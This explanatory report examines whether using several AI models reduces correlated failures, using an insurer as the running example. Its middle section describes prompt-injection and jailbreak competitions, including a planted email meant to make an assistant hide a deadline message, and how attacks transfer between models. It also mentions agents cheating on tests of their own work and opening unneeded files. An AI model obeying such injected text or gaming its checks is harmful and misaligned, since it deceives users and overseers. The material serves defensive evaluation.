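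*When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (Chen, 2026), a more recent study, tested 67 models from 21 providers, ranging from expensive flagships to cheap open models. Chen points out that if a system always returns one of its models' answers, its accuracy can't exceed 100% minus the share of questions that every model gets wrong, however the system votes or chooses among the answers.

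Of 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, there were none that all 67 models tested got wrong. Chen had reported in June that every model failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), but an audit published in September traced 16 of those failures to grading defects and the other to a truncated answer. In some cases the answer key contained an entry such as "864 inches²", which the grading software could not match to any response.

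The audit also removed most of the other apparent joint failures. It left no question that every model failed in a harder mathematics set, the AIME mathematics competition, competitive programming or GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Among 124 questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro, there was one that every model failed, and raters judged it ambiguous.

Chen had also reported that there were many more science questions that every model got wrong when the answer options were removed. But most of those questions made no sense without their options. Under the study's main grading rule, at least one model correctly answered each of the 54 that still made sense. When an answer had to be accepted by all five AI judges, there were four questions that every model got wrong.

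TeckNexus' *Running Three AI Models Instead of One Won't Save You*, an article for industrial buyers, still repeats the withdrawn figures of 5.2% for mathematics and 12.7% for the science questions without answer options. Neither figure is evidence that today's models share blind spots.

The corrected result is limited evidence against the worry that there are ordinary exam questions every model gets wrong. Finding no such questions among 330 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9%, and finding none among 54 with a rate of up to about 5%. Having so many models also makes it unlikely that all of them will be wrong. If 67 models guessed independently on a question with ten options, there would be a 99.9% chance that at least one was right.

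The insurer will probably run two or three models and won't know in advance which one will be right. The best single model in Chen's study got 98.8% of the MATH-500 problems right, so perfect selection among all 67 models could have added at most 1.2 percentage points. If the insurer runs two models, the relevant figure is how often both are wrong, which could be much higher than how often all 67 are wrong.

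### Programs written by AI models

In July 2026, researchers published a test of whether programs written by AI fail independently. They had twelve models write programs for 224 problems, in five programming languages and with three styles of prompt, and compared which tests each program failed. Programs from different models differed more in their code and their failures than programs from the same model. But programs from different models still failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

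The researchers then took majority votes among the programs. Groups of three achieved 43% of the reliability improvement they would have had if the programs failed independently, and groups of five achieved 44%. When all the programs in a group came from one model, the figure fell below 30%.

To illustrate these fractions, suppose each program fails on 10% of tests, and improvement means the reduction in that rate. If three programs failed independently, their majority vote would be wrong on 2.8% of tests, an improvement of 7.2 percentage points. Achieving 0.43 of that improvement would leave the vote wrong on 6.9% of tests. With five programs, the vote would be wrong on 0.9% of tests under independence but about 6.0% in practice, so the two extra programs would reduce the failure rate by less than one percentage point. If all three programs came from a single model, the vote would be wrong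 on at least 7.8% of tests.

By the same calculation, the student programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment achieved about 95% of the possible improvement. They failed so rarely that voting produced few wrong results, even though they failed together much more often than independent programs would. Voting can therefore still help when failures are correlated, but the AI study's result suggests that a company should not assume three AI-written programs are as good as three independent ones.

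The researchers also examined the faults by hand and found that programs with different patterns of failure often had the same underlying mistake. Two programs might be based on the same misreading of a requirement but fail on different tests because they implement that misreading differently. A count of joint test failures could then make them look more independent than they are.

### Forecasts that miss in the same direction

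In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the chance of a "yes" outcome on 568 already settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and Spiro concluded that the three were in effect "a single oracle with noise". All three models are now old.

The models may have learned some of the outcomes during training. Spiro flagged 27.1% of the questions as likely leaks because all three models had given confident, correct forecasts. Removing those questions changed the average correlation only from 0.77 to 0.78. The filter would miss a question whose outcome only one or two of the models had learned.

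A more serious problem is how Spiro calculated the errors. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, with "yes" counting as 1 and "no" as 0. The outcome is the same for every model, so it pushes all their errors in the same direction. Suppose two people forecast a set of questions, half of which turn out "yes". For each question, each person tosses a coin to choose between a forecast of 40% and one of 60%. Their forecasts are independent, but their errors have a correlation of 0.96.

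Correlations around 0.77 therefore do not show that the models share a flaw. Spiro compares them with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among human forecasters, but a fair comparison would use the same questions and calculation for models and humans.

The study's evidence of a shared bias is more convincing. On average, all three models overestimated the probability of "yes" outcomes, by about 7 percentage points for Claude, 12 for GPT-4o and 14 for Gemini. Averaging their forecasts would still leave a bias of about 11 points. Similarly, if all the insurer's models underestimated repair costs, the average of their estimates would also be too low.

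### How the baseline changes the answer

Whether models share "too many" mistakes depends on how many an analyst expects them to share anyway. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed updated data from the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. Nikhil Garg worked on both studies.

The new analysis accounted for differences in question difficulty. It gave each question a difficulty and each model an ability, and used both to predict how likely the model was to answer correctly. Only the correlation left after subtracting these predictions counted as excess. Accounting for difficulty made the correlations much smaller, and some pairs of models went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

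Eckhardt and Lee's theory explains how this can happen. In the earlier example based on their work, two models shared 250 mistakes only because some claims were ambiguous. An analyst who ignored how difficult each claim was would find a strong correlation between the models' mistakes, and one who adjusted for difficulty would find none, but in either case 250 wrong decisions got past both models.

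Adjusting for question difficulty can also hide a real shared flaw, because analysts estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in the data comes from OpenAI and they all share a blind spot, the questions in that blind spot look hard. Jo and colleagues tested this by starting with only OpenAI's models, which showed little excess correlation. As they added other developers' models, which answered some of the supposedly hard questions correctly, the excess correlation measured among OpenAI's models increased.

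Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of shared mistakes, so finding no excess correlation doesn't prove that models are independent. They concluded that the Helm data can't show whether its models share flaws beyond what question difficulty explains. In the Hugging Face data, they found some shared structure: the models formed clusters that seemed to reflect who had built them and how, rather than which subjects they were good at.

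*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), a report from the website Future Shock, found a similar effect in data on 395 models. The typical agreement between a pair of models was 0.498, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. After an adjustment for question difficulty, the typical correlation was −0.018. Only about 4% of the possible pairs had answered enough of the same questions to be compared. In a new test, ten models answered the same 1,500 questions, and a small positive correlation remained between models from different families.

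Zinner also found that the models' patterns of failure hardly matched their developers' names. This is hard to reconcile with the clusters on Hugging Face, but names may be a poor guide to what models have in common. Two companies can adapt the same open model, and one company can sell models it trained in quite different ways.

### Shared training data and shared inputs

Models can fail together because the same information was missing from all their training data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses mathematically when several models trained on one dataset will all get the same case wrong. Retraining on the same data with different random choices can help if the mistake comes from randomness in the training process, but it usually won't if the data contains nothing about the case.

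Suppose one claim in 1,000 involves an unusual kind of water damage, and the insurer trains its models on 1,000 past claims. The chance that none of those claims involves such damage is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, and in that case every model may mishandle it. With 5,000 claims, the chance falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues proved that in some cases like this, only more data can make it unlikely that all the models fail together. Foundation models learn from far more text than that, but models from several developers could still all mishandle a rare type of claim that hardly appears in public text.

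Models can also fail together because they receive the same bad input. In *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* (2026), Zinner asked eight AI services to repair corrupted records. In one condition, all eight received the same corrupted version of a record. In the other, each received a version drawn at random from the same pool.

| | Separately drawn versions | Same version |
|---|---|---|
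| Average failure rate | 59.23% | 59.91% |
| Records that all eight failed to repair | 4.59% | 6.98% |

Giving every service the same version hardly changed the average failure rate, but cases in which all eight failed became about 50% more common. Measuring only average accuracy would have missed this. The result is tentative because the records were artificial and the study did not meet its own criteria for confirming the effect.

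At the insurer, both models might read text that one scanning program extracted from an invoice. If the program misread £1,000 as £7,000, both models could approve the wrong amount, however different they are. Giving the second model the original image would remove that shared source of error.

Changing the AI service sometimes helps more than changing the source of information. In two comparisons in Zinner's first study, it did more to reduce the overlap between the models' failures.

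### What an organisation should test on its own work

A false invoice that gets past both models costs the insurer the same whether it was unusually convincing or the models share a quirk. The insurer can therefore measure its joint failures without settling the dispute over baselines, but it needs to know their cause to choose a remedy. If the cases are simply difficult, it needs better evidence, a stronger model or a person. If the models share a quirk, replacing the second model with a different one may fix the problem.

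The right measure depends on how the insurer combines the models' answers.

| Use of the models | What to measure |
|---|---|
| A second model reviews payments | Share of the first model's wrong approvals that the second also approves |
| Three models vote | Share of cases in which at least two give the same wrong answer |
| Staff investigate anything either model flags | Share of real problems that both miss |
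| Software chooses which model's answer to use | All-wrong rate, and how often the software picks a wrong answer when a right one was available |

The insurer should test a reviewer on false invoices that its main model has already approved, because those are the ones the reviewer needs to catch. In the earlier test with 200 false invoices, the main model missed 20 and the second model caught 8 of those. With only 20 cases, the second model's true catch rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. If the insurer collected 200 missed invoices and the second model caught 80, the range would narrow to about 33% to 47%. Collecting 200 misses would take about 2,000 false invoices if the main model misses 10% of them.

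The insurer should then give the same 200 false invoices to a fresh copy of its main model, with the reviewer's instructions. If the copy catches 60 and the other developer's model catches 80, most of the benefit comes from having a second review, and using another developer's model adds 20 more catches. The test also needs genuine invoices, because a reviewer that rejected half of all invoices at random would catch about 100 of the 200 false ones but would be useless, since it would also reject about half the genuine ones.

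People should read every case that both models appear to get wrong, since Chen's supposed blind spots came from the grading. They should also count results separately for each important type of claim, because a good average can hide a type on which both models usually fail. Results for a type with few test cases will be very uncertain. As TeckNexus points out, models that fail together on two of fifty test cases could have a true joint failure rate as high as 12%.

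Finally, the insurer should run the test with the same scanning software, search tools and instructions it uses every day, and repeat the test whenever either developer changes its model. An update could make the reviewer more accurate overall but worse at catching the main model's mistakes, if the two models' remaining errors become more alike.

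## Whether one attack works on many models

Two models that rarely make the same ordinary mistakes might still be vulnerable to the same attack, because an attacker can search for inputs that make a model fail. An attack transfers if it was made for one model and also works on another. Researchers have studied transfer for prompt injections and for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model ignore its safeguards. Both kinds of attack transfer most easily between related models and from strong models to weaker ones.

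### Why an attack may carry over

Every major developer trains its models to follow instructions, which makes them useful but also exposes them to prompt injection. A model that follows instructions well may also follow one hidden in an invoice. Developers also train on much of the same public text, so their models may represent information in similar ways. An attack that makes a forbidden request resemble an ordinary one could therefore work on several of them.

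Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, links models more closely because it may copy weaknesses along with skills. Different models' safety training can also overlap. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open model from the company Reflection, lists jailbreak data from Gray Swan among its training material. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people attack AI models. If several developers train against the same collection of attacks, their models may all be vulnerable to attacks missing from it.

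### The 2026 prompt-injection competition

In one of these competitions, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models from nine developers (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). In the 41 scenarios, agents used business tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In one, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controlled a marketing email and tried to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

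The participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, about 3.2% of the total, and at least once against every model. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and against Opus in 13. The other four scenarios were in a trial round, which the main success rates exclude.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored around 85% on a test of graduate-level science, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across all the models, the correlation between science scores and attack success was weak enough that it could be due to chance.

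These rates don't predict how often real attacks would succeed. The participants could read the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, and the organisers asked suppliers to turn off their extra filters. But each attack had only one chance to work, whereas a real attacker might build up to a request over several messages.

A larger competition in spring 2025 had produced similar results. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), nearly 2,000 participants attacked 22 models 1.8 million times and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Gray Swan reported success rates of 1.47% to 6.49% for individual models. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the less robust ones too, and models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had similar weaknesses. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou said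 that 15% to 50% of the attacks also worked on other models.

### Attacks that beat the strongest model

To measure transfer after the 2026 competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Forty-four of these attacks had originally succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. Between 44% and 81% of those 44 also worked on each of the other models.

Attacks that beat weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. None of the attacks that beat Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they worked 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary by the US government centre that helped with the analysis, also describes this one-way pattern.

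Each percentage in the range of 44% to 81% is the share of successful Opus attacks that also beat one particular other model. The share that beat every model could be lower than 44%. The percentages also don't measure how well a typical attack works, since 99.5% of attempts on Opus failed. With only 44 attacks, a result of 44% is compatible with a true rate of about 30% to 59%.

Attacks did not always work again even on the model they had originally beaten, though at least half did for the Claude and GPT models. An attack that had beaten Opus may therefore have been about as likely to beat another company's model as to beat Opus again.

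The one-way pattern arises partly because fewer attacks succeed against strong models. Suppose the same 1,000 attacks are tried on two models, and 5 beat the strong one while 85 beat the weak one. All 5 might also beat the weak model, but at most 5 of the 85, or 6%, can beat the strong one. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on the strongest models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. They may be right, but the pattern would appear even without such a difference.

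The size of the overlap is better evidence of shared weakness. If the two models failed independently, only 8.5% of the attacks that beat the strong model would also beat the weak one, compared with at least 44% in the competition. But some of that overlap may come from the scenarios. Opus failed in only about a third of them, and if those scenarios were easy to attack on any model, attacks from them would transfer well. Participants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another, which would increase the overlap.

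In two studies of open models, some attacks worked on more than one model. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), jailbreaks found on a model with 70 billion parameters worked 92% of the time on one with 8 billion, but most jailbreaks found on other models failed on the largest model. *CounterSteer* (2026) replayed prompt injections from another public challenge on two unrelated models. Most failed, but 62 worked on both, far more than chance would produce. The success rate rose from 7% to 25% when the researchers removed the scenario's warnings against hidden instructions, so the software around a model can matter as much as the choice of model.

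Attackers also don't always need to start again for each target. One participant in the 2026 competition wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that between them worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

### Newer models

The models in that competition are now old. Dziemian and colleagues said they would try to update the benchmark quarterly through further competitions. Some newer models are harder to attack. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark, and later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on that benchmark. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their 2,679 attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

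However, a newer or larger model is not always safer. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, 26.3% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5, compared with 12.6% against the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. Gray Swan gives developers the attacks that succeeded against their models. Training on these attacks may improve a model's score against similar attacks more than its resistance to new ones.

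These newer results give a separate success rate for each model, so they don't show whether attacks on today's strongest models still transfer to other models as widely as the 44 attacks on Opus did.

### What transfer means for a buyer

Whether a second model helps depends on what it is allowed to do. In the earlier example, 5 of 1,000 attacks succeed against the strong model and 85 of the same 1,000 succeed against the weak one. If 3 attacks succeed against both, then 60% of the attacks that work on the strong model also work on the weak one, which is within the range from the competition.

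| How the insurer uses the models | Successful attacks out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Strong model only | 5 |
| Weak model only | 85 |
| Either model can release a payment | 87 |
| Both models must approve a payment | 3 |

If either model can release a payment, adding the weak model makes a successful attack about 17 times as likely. If both must approve, the weak model stops two of the five attacks that would have gotten past the strong one. It would stop many more if the models failed independently, because then only about 0.4 attacks in 1,000 would get past both.

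The last row assumes that the same text has the same effect on both models. A reviewer that can only approve or reject a payment might ignore an instruction written for an agent that makes payments, but an attacker who knew about the reviewer could write instructions for both.

Attackers can also try more than once. In ten independent attempts, an attacker would have about a 5% chance of beating the strong model at least once and a 59% chance of beating the weak one.

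The research organisation FAR.AI uses the slogan that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares the cost of jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Someone who wants that kind of help can choose the model that is easiest to jailbreak. An attacker who wants the insurer's money has fewer models to choose from, because the target must read outside material and have access to something valuable.

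The insurer could therefore let a weaker model translate letters if that model can't open customer records or make payments. For an agent that reads strangers' emails and can also move money, these results support the earlier argument for choosing the most robust model. A model from a second family is more useful there as an additional approver than as another agent with the same powers.

### Whether similar models share weaknesses

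In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested whether similarity between models predicts whether a jailbreak that works on one also works on another. They applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to each of 313 harmful requests, which produced 10,329 inputs. They gave every input to 20 open models and collected ten answers from each model.

They measured similarity with 10,000 ordinary prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others that a model represented most similarly internally, then counted how many were also on a second model's list. If 60 prompts were on both lists, the lists would contain 140 different prompts, and the similarity would be 60 ÷ 140, or 0.43.

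The more similar two models were, the better an attack's strength against one predicted its success against the other. No highly similar pair had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer, so a low similarity score doesn't show that a pair is safe. The study's 380 pairs count each combination of models twice, once in each direction. Its main measure averages the two directions, so it can't show whether attacks pass more easily from strong models to weak ones.

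Angell and colleagues also found that distillation can increase transfer. They trained three models on harmless answers from a model in another family, while preserving each trained model's own refusals. In one case, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, so the two models shared about 59 of every 100 nearest prompts instead of 44. Jailbreaks that were strong against the trained model then worked more often on the model it had learned from. Two models can therefore come to share weaknesses even if neither learns harmful answers from the other.

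An insurer can't measure similarity this way for hosted models, because it can't see inside them. But it can ask suppliers which base model they started from and whose outputs they trained on, and it can run the same test attacks on each model.

### Why some attacks don't carry over

Some attacks change the text or image a model receives, while others directly change the numbers it computes internally. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks on the input can work on other models, but attacks on the internal numbers usually can't unless the models represent information in closely matching ways.

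Suppose one network stores two numbers, *a* and *b*, and gives *a* as its answer. A second network stores *b* first and *a* second, but also gives *a* as its answer, so any change to the input affects both answers equally. But adding 1 to the first stored number in each network raises the first network's answer by 1 and doesn't change the second's.

Real models store thousands of numbers, so an internal attack made for one network will have much less effect on a second network that computes the same function but stores its numbers in a randomly rotated form. With 4,096 numbers, the effect is on average only about 1.2% as large, and it is as likely to help the second network as to harm it.

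In experiments, internal attacks on one language model mostly failed on models from other developers, but they often worked across 13 versions of a single Llama model that differed in the amount and kind of further training. Two products built on the same open model may therefore share even these weaknesses.

Earlier studies found that images altered to jailbreak one model did not work on others. Gupta and colleagues think this is because each model converts images into its own internal form. These differences between models might help protect the insurer from altered claim photos, but they give little protection from hostile emails and invoices, which attack through the text.

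Not every text attack transfers, either. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested text automatically optimised against one small Qwen model. It worked about 22% to 36% of the time on other Qwen models, but less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Using a different model family seems to protect well against attacks tuned this closely to one model, but less well against those people devised in the competitions.

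### How many attacks it takes to beat a whole group

Transfer rates describe one pair of models at a time. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how many different attacks are needed to compromise a group of models. Its score, systemic adversarial robustness, is the smallest number of attacks that together beat a chosen share of the models, divided by the number of models in the group. A low score means that a few attacks can beat that share.

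The table shows two invented groups of five models, A to E.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 beats | A, B, C and D | A |
| Attack 2 beats | E | B |
| Attack 3 beats | None | C |
| Attack 4 beats | None | D |
| Attack 5 beats | None | E |
| Attacks needed to beat four models | 1 (score 0.2) | 4 (score 0.8) |
| Attacks needed to beat all five | 2 (score 0.4) | 5 (score 1.0) |

In both groups, exactly one attack works on each model, so testing the models individually would make the groups look equally secure. But an attacker can compromise 80% of Group 1 with a single attack and would need four for the same share of Group 2. A high score makes it harder for an attacker to stop all the insurer's work at once, but does not prevent a thief from stealing records through the easiest model to compromise.

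In a small experiment, groups of programs that recognise handwritten digits needed more attacks when their designs and training varied than when they differed only in their random starting values. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues then studied language models before and after distillation from a common teacher. They trained two groups on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and then on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6.

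| Average number of attacks needed to beat every model | Before distillation | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, five of them Qwen | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

After both rounds, an attacker needed 47% fewer attacks to beat the whole group of six and 29% fewer to beat the group of eight. If the search failed to beat the whole group on a request, the averages count that request as needing one attack per model. A more skilful attacker might need fewer attacks than the search did.

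Some of the fall may have come from the models becoming weaker individually. But in a separate group of ten small models, the group score fell by 15% and individual robustness by only 5.3%, so weaker individual models probably don't explain all of it. The main comparison is between the same models before and after training, and any further training can damage a model's safeguards. Comparing the trained models with similar ones that had each learned from a different teacher would be more convincing.

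The finding is still a reason for a buyer to check more than who developed a model. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that people have trained open models from five developers on outputs attributed to Claude Opus 4.5. An insurer that chose two of those models for variety could end up with two that learned from the same model.

### Tests on deployed systems

None of these experiments compared a company that runs several models with an otherwise identical company that runs one. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested a realistic system of six agents using three older models. But for each type of attack they reported only the highest success rate among the three, so their results can't show whether mixing models would have helped. They found that controls such as limiting each agent's tools and checking the messages between agents reduced the share of attacks that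 succeeded from 31.2% to 4.2%. A fair comparison would have to keep such controls the same, or researchers might credit the variety of models with protection that came from the controls.

For the insurer, a useful test would build the twelve workflows in four ways:

- every workflow on the strongest model
- a different model in each department
- the strongest model, with a copy of itself approving risky actions
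- the strongest model, with a second model family approving them

Testers would then attack each version with the same time and budget. They should know how it works, because real attackers may find out, and they should use new attacks that the developers haven't trained the models to resist. For each attack, they would record which models failed, how many workflows the attacker reached, whether any money or data left the company, and how long staff took to notice. They would also have to repeat each attack, since models' answers vary.

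Separate models would do better if attackers rarely reached more than one department, while the single strong model would do better if attackers kept getting in through the weakest model and moving on to the other departments. The last two versions would show how much protection comes from using a different model and how much from simply having a second review.

Such a test would need many successful attacks on a strong model. Suppose a copy of the main model approves 80% of the attacks that beat the original, and a different model approves 60%. Testers would need about 80 attacks in each comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only 0.5% of attempts succeeded, finding 80 would take about 16,000 attempts. One insurer could hardly make that many alone, but the 2026 competition collected about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 in three weeks.

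## Whether a different model is better at catching misbehaviour

An AI agent can misbehave without anyone attacking it. It might open files it doesn't need, cheat on a test of its own work, or approve an invoice it should have questioned. Staff at the insurer can look for this by comparing an agent's actions with its usual behaviour, which is easier when every department uses the same system. They can also have a second model review what the agent does, which should work better if the two models have different blind spots.

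### What a shared system makes easier to see

Suppose the insurer's agents take 10,000 actions a day, and in 1% of them an agent opens a customer file that its task didn't obviously require. On one shared system, staff would expect about 100 of these openings a day, with random variation usually between 80 and 120. If a fault increased the rate by 30%, the extra 30 openings would probably stand out on the first day.

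If the same work is divided among four systems, each one produces about 25 such openings a day, usually between 15 and 35. The same fault in one of them adds only seven or eight a day, which looks like ordinary variation, so it would take about four days of data to stand out as clearly as it did in the shared system. By then the fault has caused about 30 extra openings, as many as it caused in one day in the shared system. In this example, having less data from each system delays the discovery but doesn't increase the harm.

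Keeping four baselines up to date is more work than keeping one, though. If each developer changes its model every three months, staff have to relearn what is normal sixteen times a year instead of four. A known fault is also easier to trace when there is only one model. If the developer reports that its model sometimes skips a required check, staff can find the affected cases by searching one log. With four models, they also have to find out whether the other three have a similar fault and what it looks like in each log.

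Logs are harder to compare if each department's own model rates how suspicious its agents' actions are. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared how models from different providers scored the same company calls. Scores from two 2026 models, one from OpenAI and one from Google, had a correlation of 0.92 for sentiment but only 0.61 for how specific the language was. A suspicion score of 70 might therefore mean quite different things coming from different models. The insurer could avoid this by having one model score every department's log, whichever models the departments use.

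A baseline reveals changes in behaviour, so it can't reveal a fault that was there from the start. If the claims model has always approved a certain kind of forged invoice, those approvals are part of its baseline. A second model that rejects the invoices would give staff a reason to investigate.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), researchers had AI agents redo the analyses in ten research papers in many reasonable ways. When a second company's model repeated the work, its results agreed with the first model's between 45% and 88% of the time, depending on the paper. For one paper, the second model never proposed a statistical control that the first had used in every version of the analysis. The paper's finding held up in 46% of the second model's versions but only 10% of the first's. Comparing the models exposed an important choice that staff would have missed using either one alone.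 But if the insurer's models disagreed that often, staff would have far too many cases to investigate.

### How much a second reviewer catches

In this example, each reviewer misses 20% of bad actions and wrongly flags 2% of legitimate ones. The insurer adds a second reviewer and stops an action if either one flags it. The formula given earlier for two equally accurate models puts the share of bad actions that both miss at 0.04 + 0.16*r*, where *r* is the correlation between their misses. The table assumes 10,000 legitimate actions a day and the same correlation for false alarms as for misses.

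| Second reviewer | Bad actions that both miss | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 200 |
| Near-copy, correlation 0.9 | 18.4% | 220 |
| Different model, correlation 0.5 | 12% | 298 |
| Different model, independent | 4% | 396 |
| Independent but misses 50% | 10% | 396 |

The last reviewer is much worse than the first, but adding it halves the miss rate, from 20% to 10%. It helps more than a near-copy of the first reviewer, even though the near-copy misses only 20% alone. A buyer who chose by individual score would therefore pick the less useful reviewer here.

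The near-copy has the advantage of adding few false alarms, because it mostly flags the same actions as the first reviewer. If there are ten bad actions a day, the near-copy catches one more about every six days and adds 20 false alarms a day. The equally good independent reviewer catches 1.6 more a day and adds 196 false alarms a day. Both add about 120 false alarms for each extra catch, but the independent reviewer catches ten times as many of the bad actions that the first reviewer missed. The weaker independent reviewer adds 196 false alarms for each extra catch.

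The insurer could instead stop an action only if both reviewers flag it. With independent reviewers of equal skill, false alarms would fall to about four a day, but 36% of bad actions would get through, more than with one reviewer. That rule makes sense only when false alarms are very disruptive and a missed action is easy to reverse.

Calculations like these can be quite accurate if the correlation is measured in real tests. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) predicted how accurate groups of AI judges would be when they voted. On two sets of questions, the predictions were typically off by 8 to 9 percentage points when they assumed the judges were independent, and by less than one point when they used the measured correlation.

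### Judges that give similar models higher marks

The best-known study of similarity between a reviewer and the model it reviews is *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025). They first needed a measure of similarity that didn't rise merely because two models were accurate, since two models that are each right 95% of the time will agree on most questions whatever their faults. Their measure, called CAPA, is

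(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would choose the same option if each spread its wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. If two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions, by chance they would both be right on 64% and choose the same wrong option on 1.3% (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3), so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually choose the same option on 80% of questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. Independent models score 0, and identical, fully confident ones score 1.

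CAPA also uses the probability each model gives each option. If one model splits 51% to 49% between two options and another splits 49% to 51%, CAPA treats them as agreeing about half the time, while a simple count of matching answers would treat them as disagreeing completely.

For the main experiment, Goel and colleagues asked 39 models to answer 8,707 questions from a difficult general-knowledge test twice, once by choosing an option and once in their own words. Nine judge models, some of them also among the 39, then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the answer key. Goel and colleagues used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judges.

 

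All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to themselves. One judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's. The Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. More accurate models also tend to be more similar to a good judge, so Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. Similarity and score still correlated, at 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge. Kim and colleagues' finding that judges overrate weaker models from their own developer fits this pattern.

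In a second experiment, weaker models labelled training data for stronger ones. The stronger models improved more when their mistakes differed from the weaker models' mistakes, so differences between models seem to help in training as well as in marking.

Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more capable models made more similar mistakes, as in Kim and colleagues' data. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty didn't explain the trend. Jo and colleagues' later work on data from the same leaderboard suggests that difficulty may explain more of the trend than Goel and colleagues concluded.

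Goel and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the study. It shows only a correlation, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to its judge without also changing its ability. It also measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions. A judge can be good at marking exam answers and poor at noticing that an agent has exceeded its authority, or the reverse.

### Tests with newer judges

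*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges. Each had to pick the better of two answers in 400 cases and was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between the errors of a leading model and those of a small open model was 0.07.

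These figures provide real inputs for a version of the two-reviewer calculation. A leading model is wrong in about 8% of cases, and a small open one in about 34%.

| Pair of judges | Both wrong | Judges disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models | 4.8% | 6.5% |
| A leading model and a small open one | 3.6% | 35% |
| Two leading models, if independent | 0.6% | 14.7% |

The small model leaves fewer shared errors even though it is wrong four times as often. But somebody would have to settle a disagreement in more than a third of cases, so the second leading model is probably the better choice unless the stakes are very high. Small models also didn't improve majority voting. A vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a larger group that included five small ones.

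The same three models did worse as judges on 300 pairs from a dataset about safe answers, where they were right 71% of the time and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. At those rates, adding a second leading model would reduce the share of all verdicts that are wrong and go unquestioned from 29% to about 21%.

Hossain and colleagues also checked whether difficult cases explained the overlap. Adjusting for difficulty hardly changed the correlation on the first dataset and lowered it slightly on the second. However, they estimated difficulty from the small models' mistakes, and different cases may be hard for large models.

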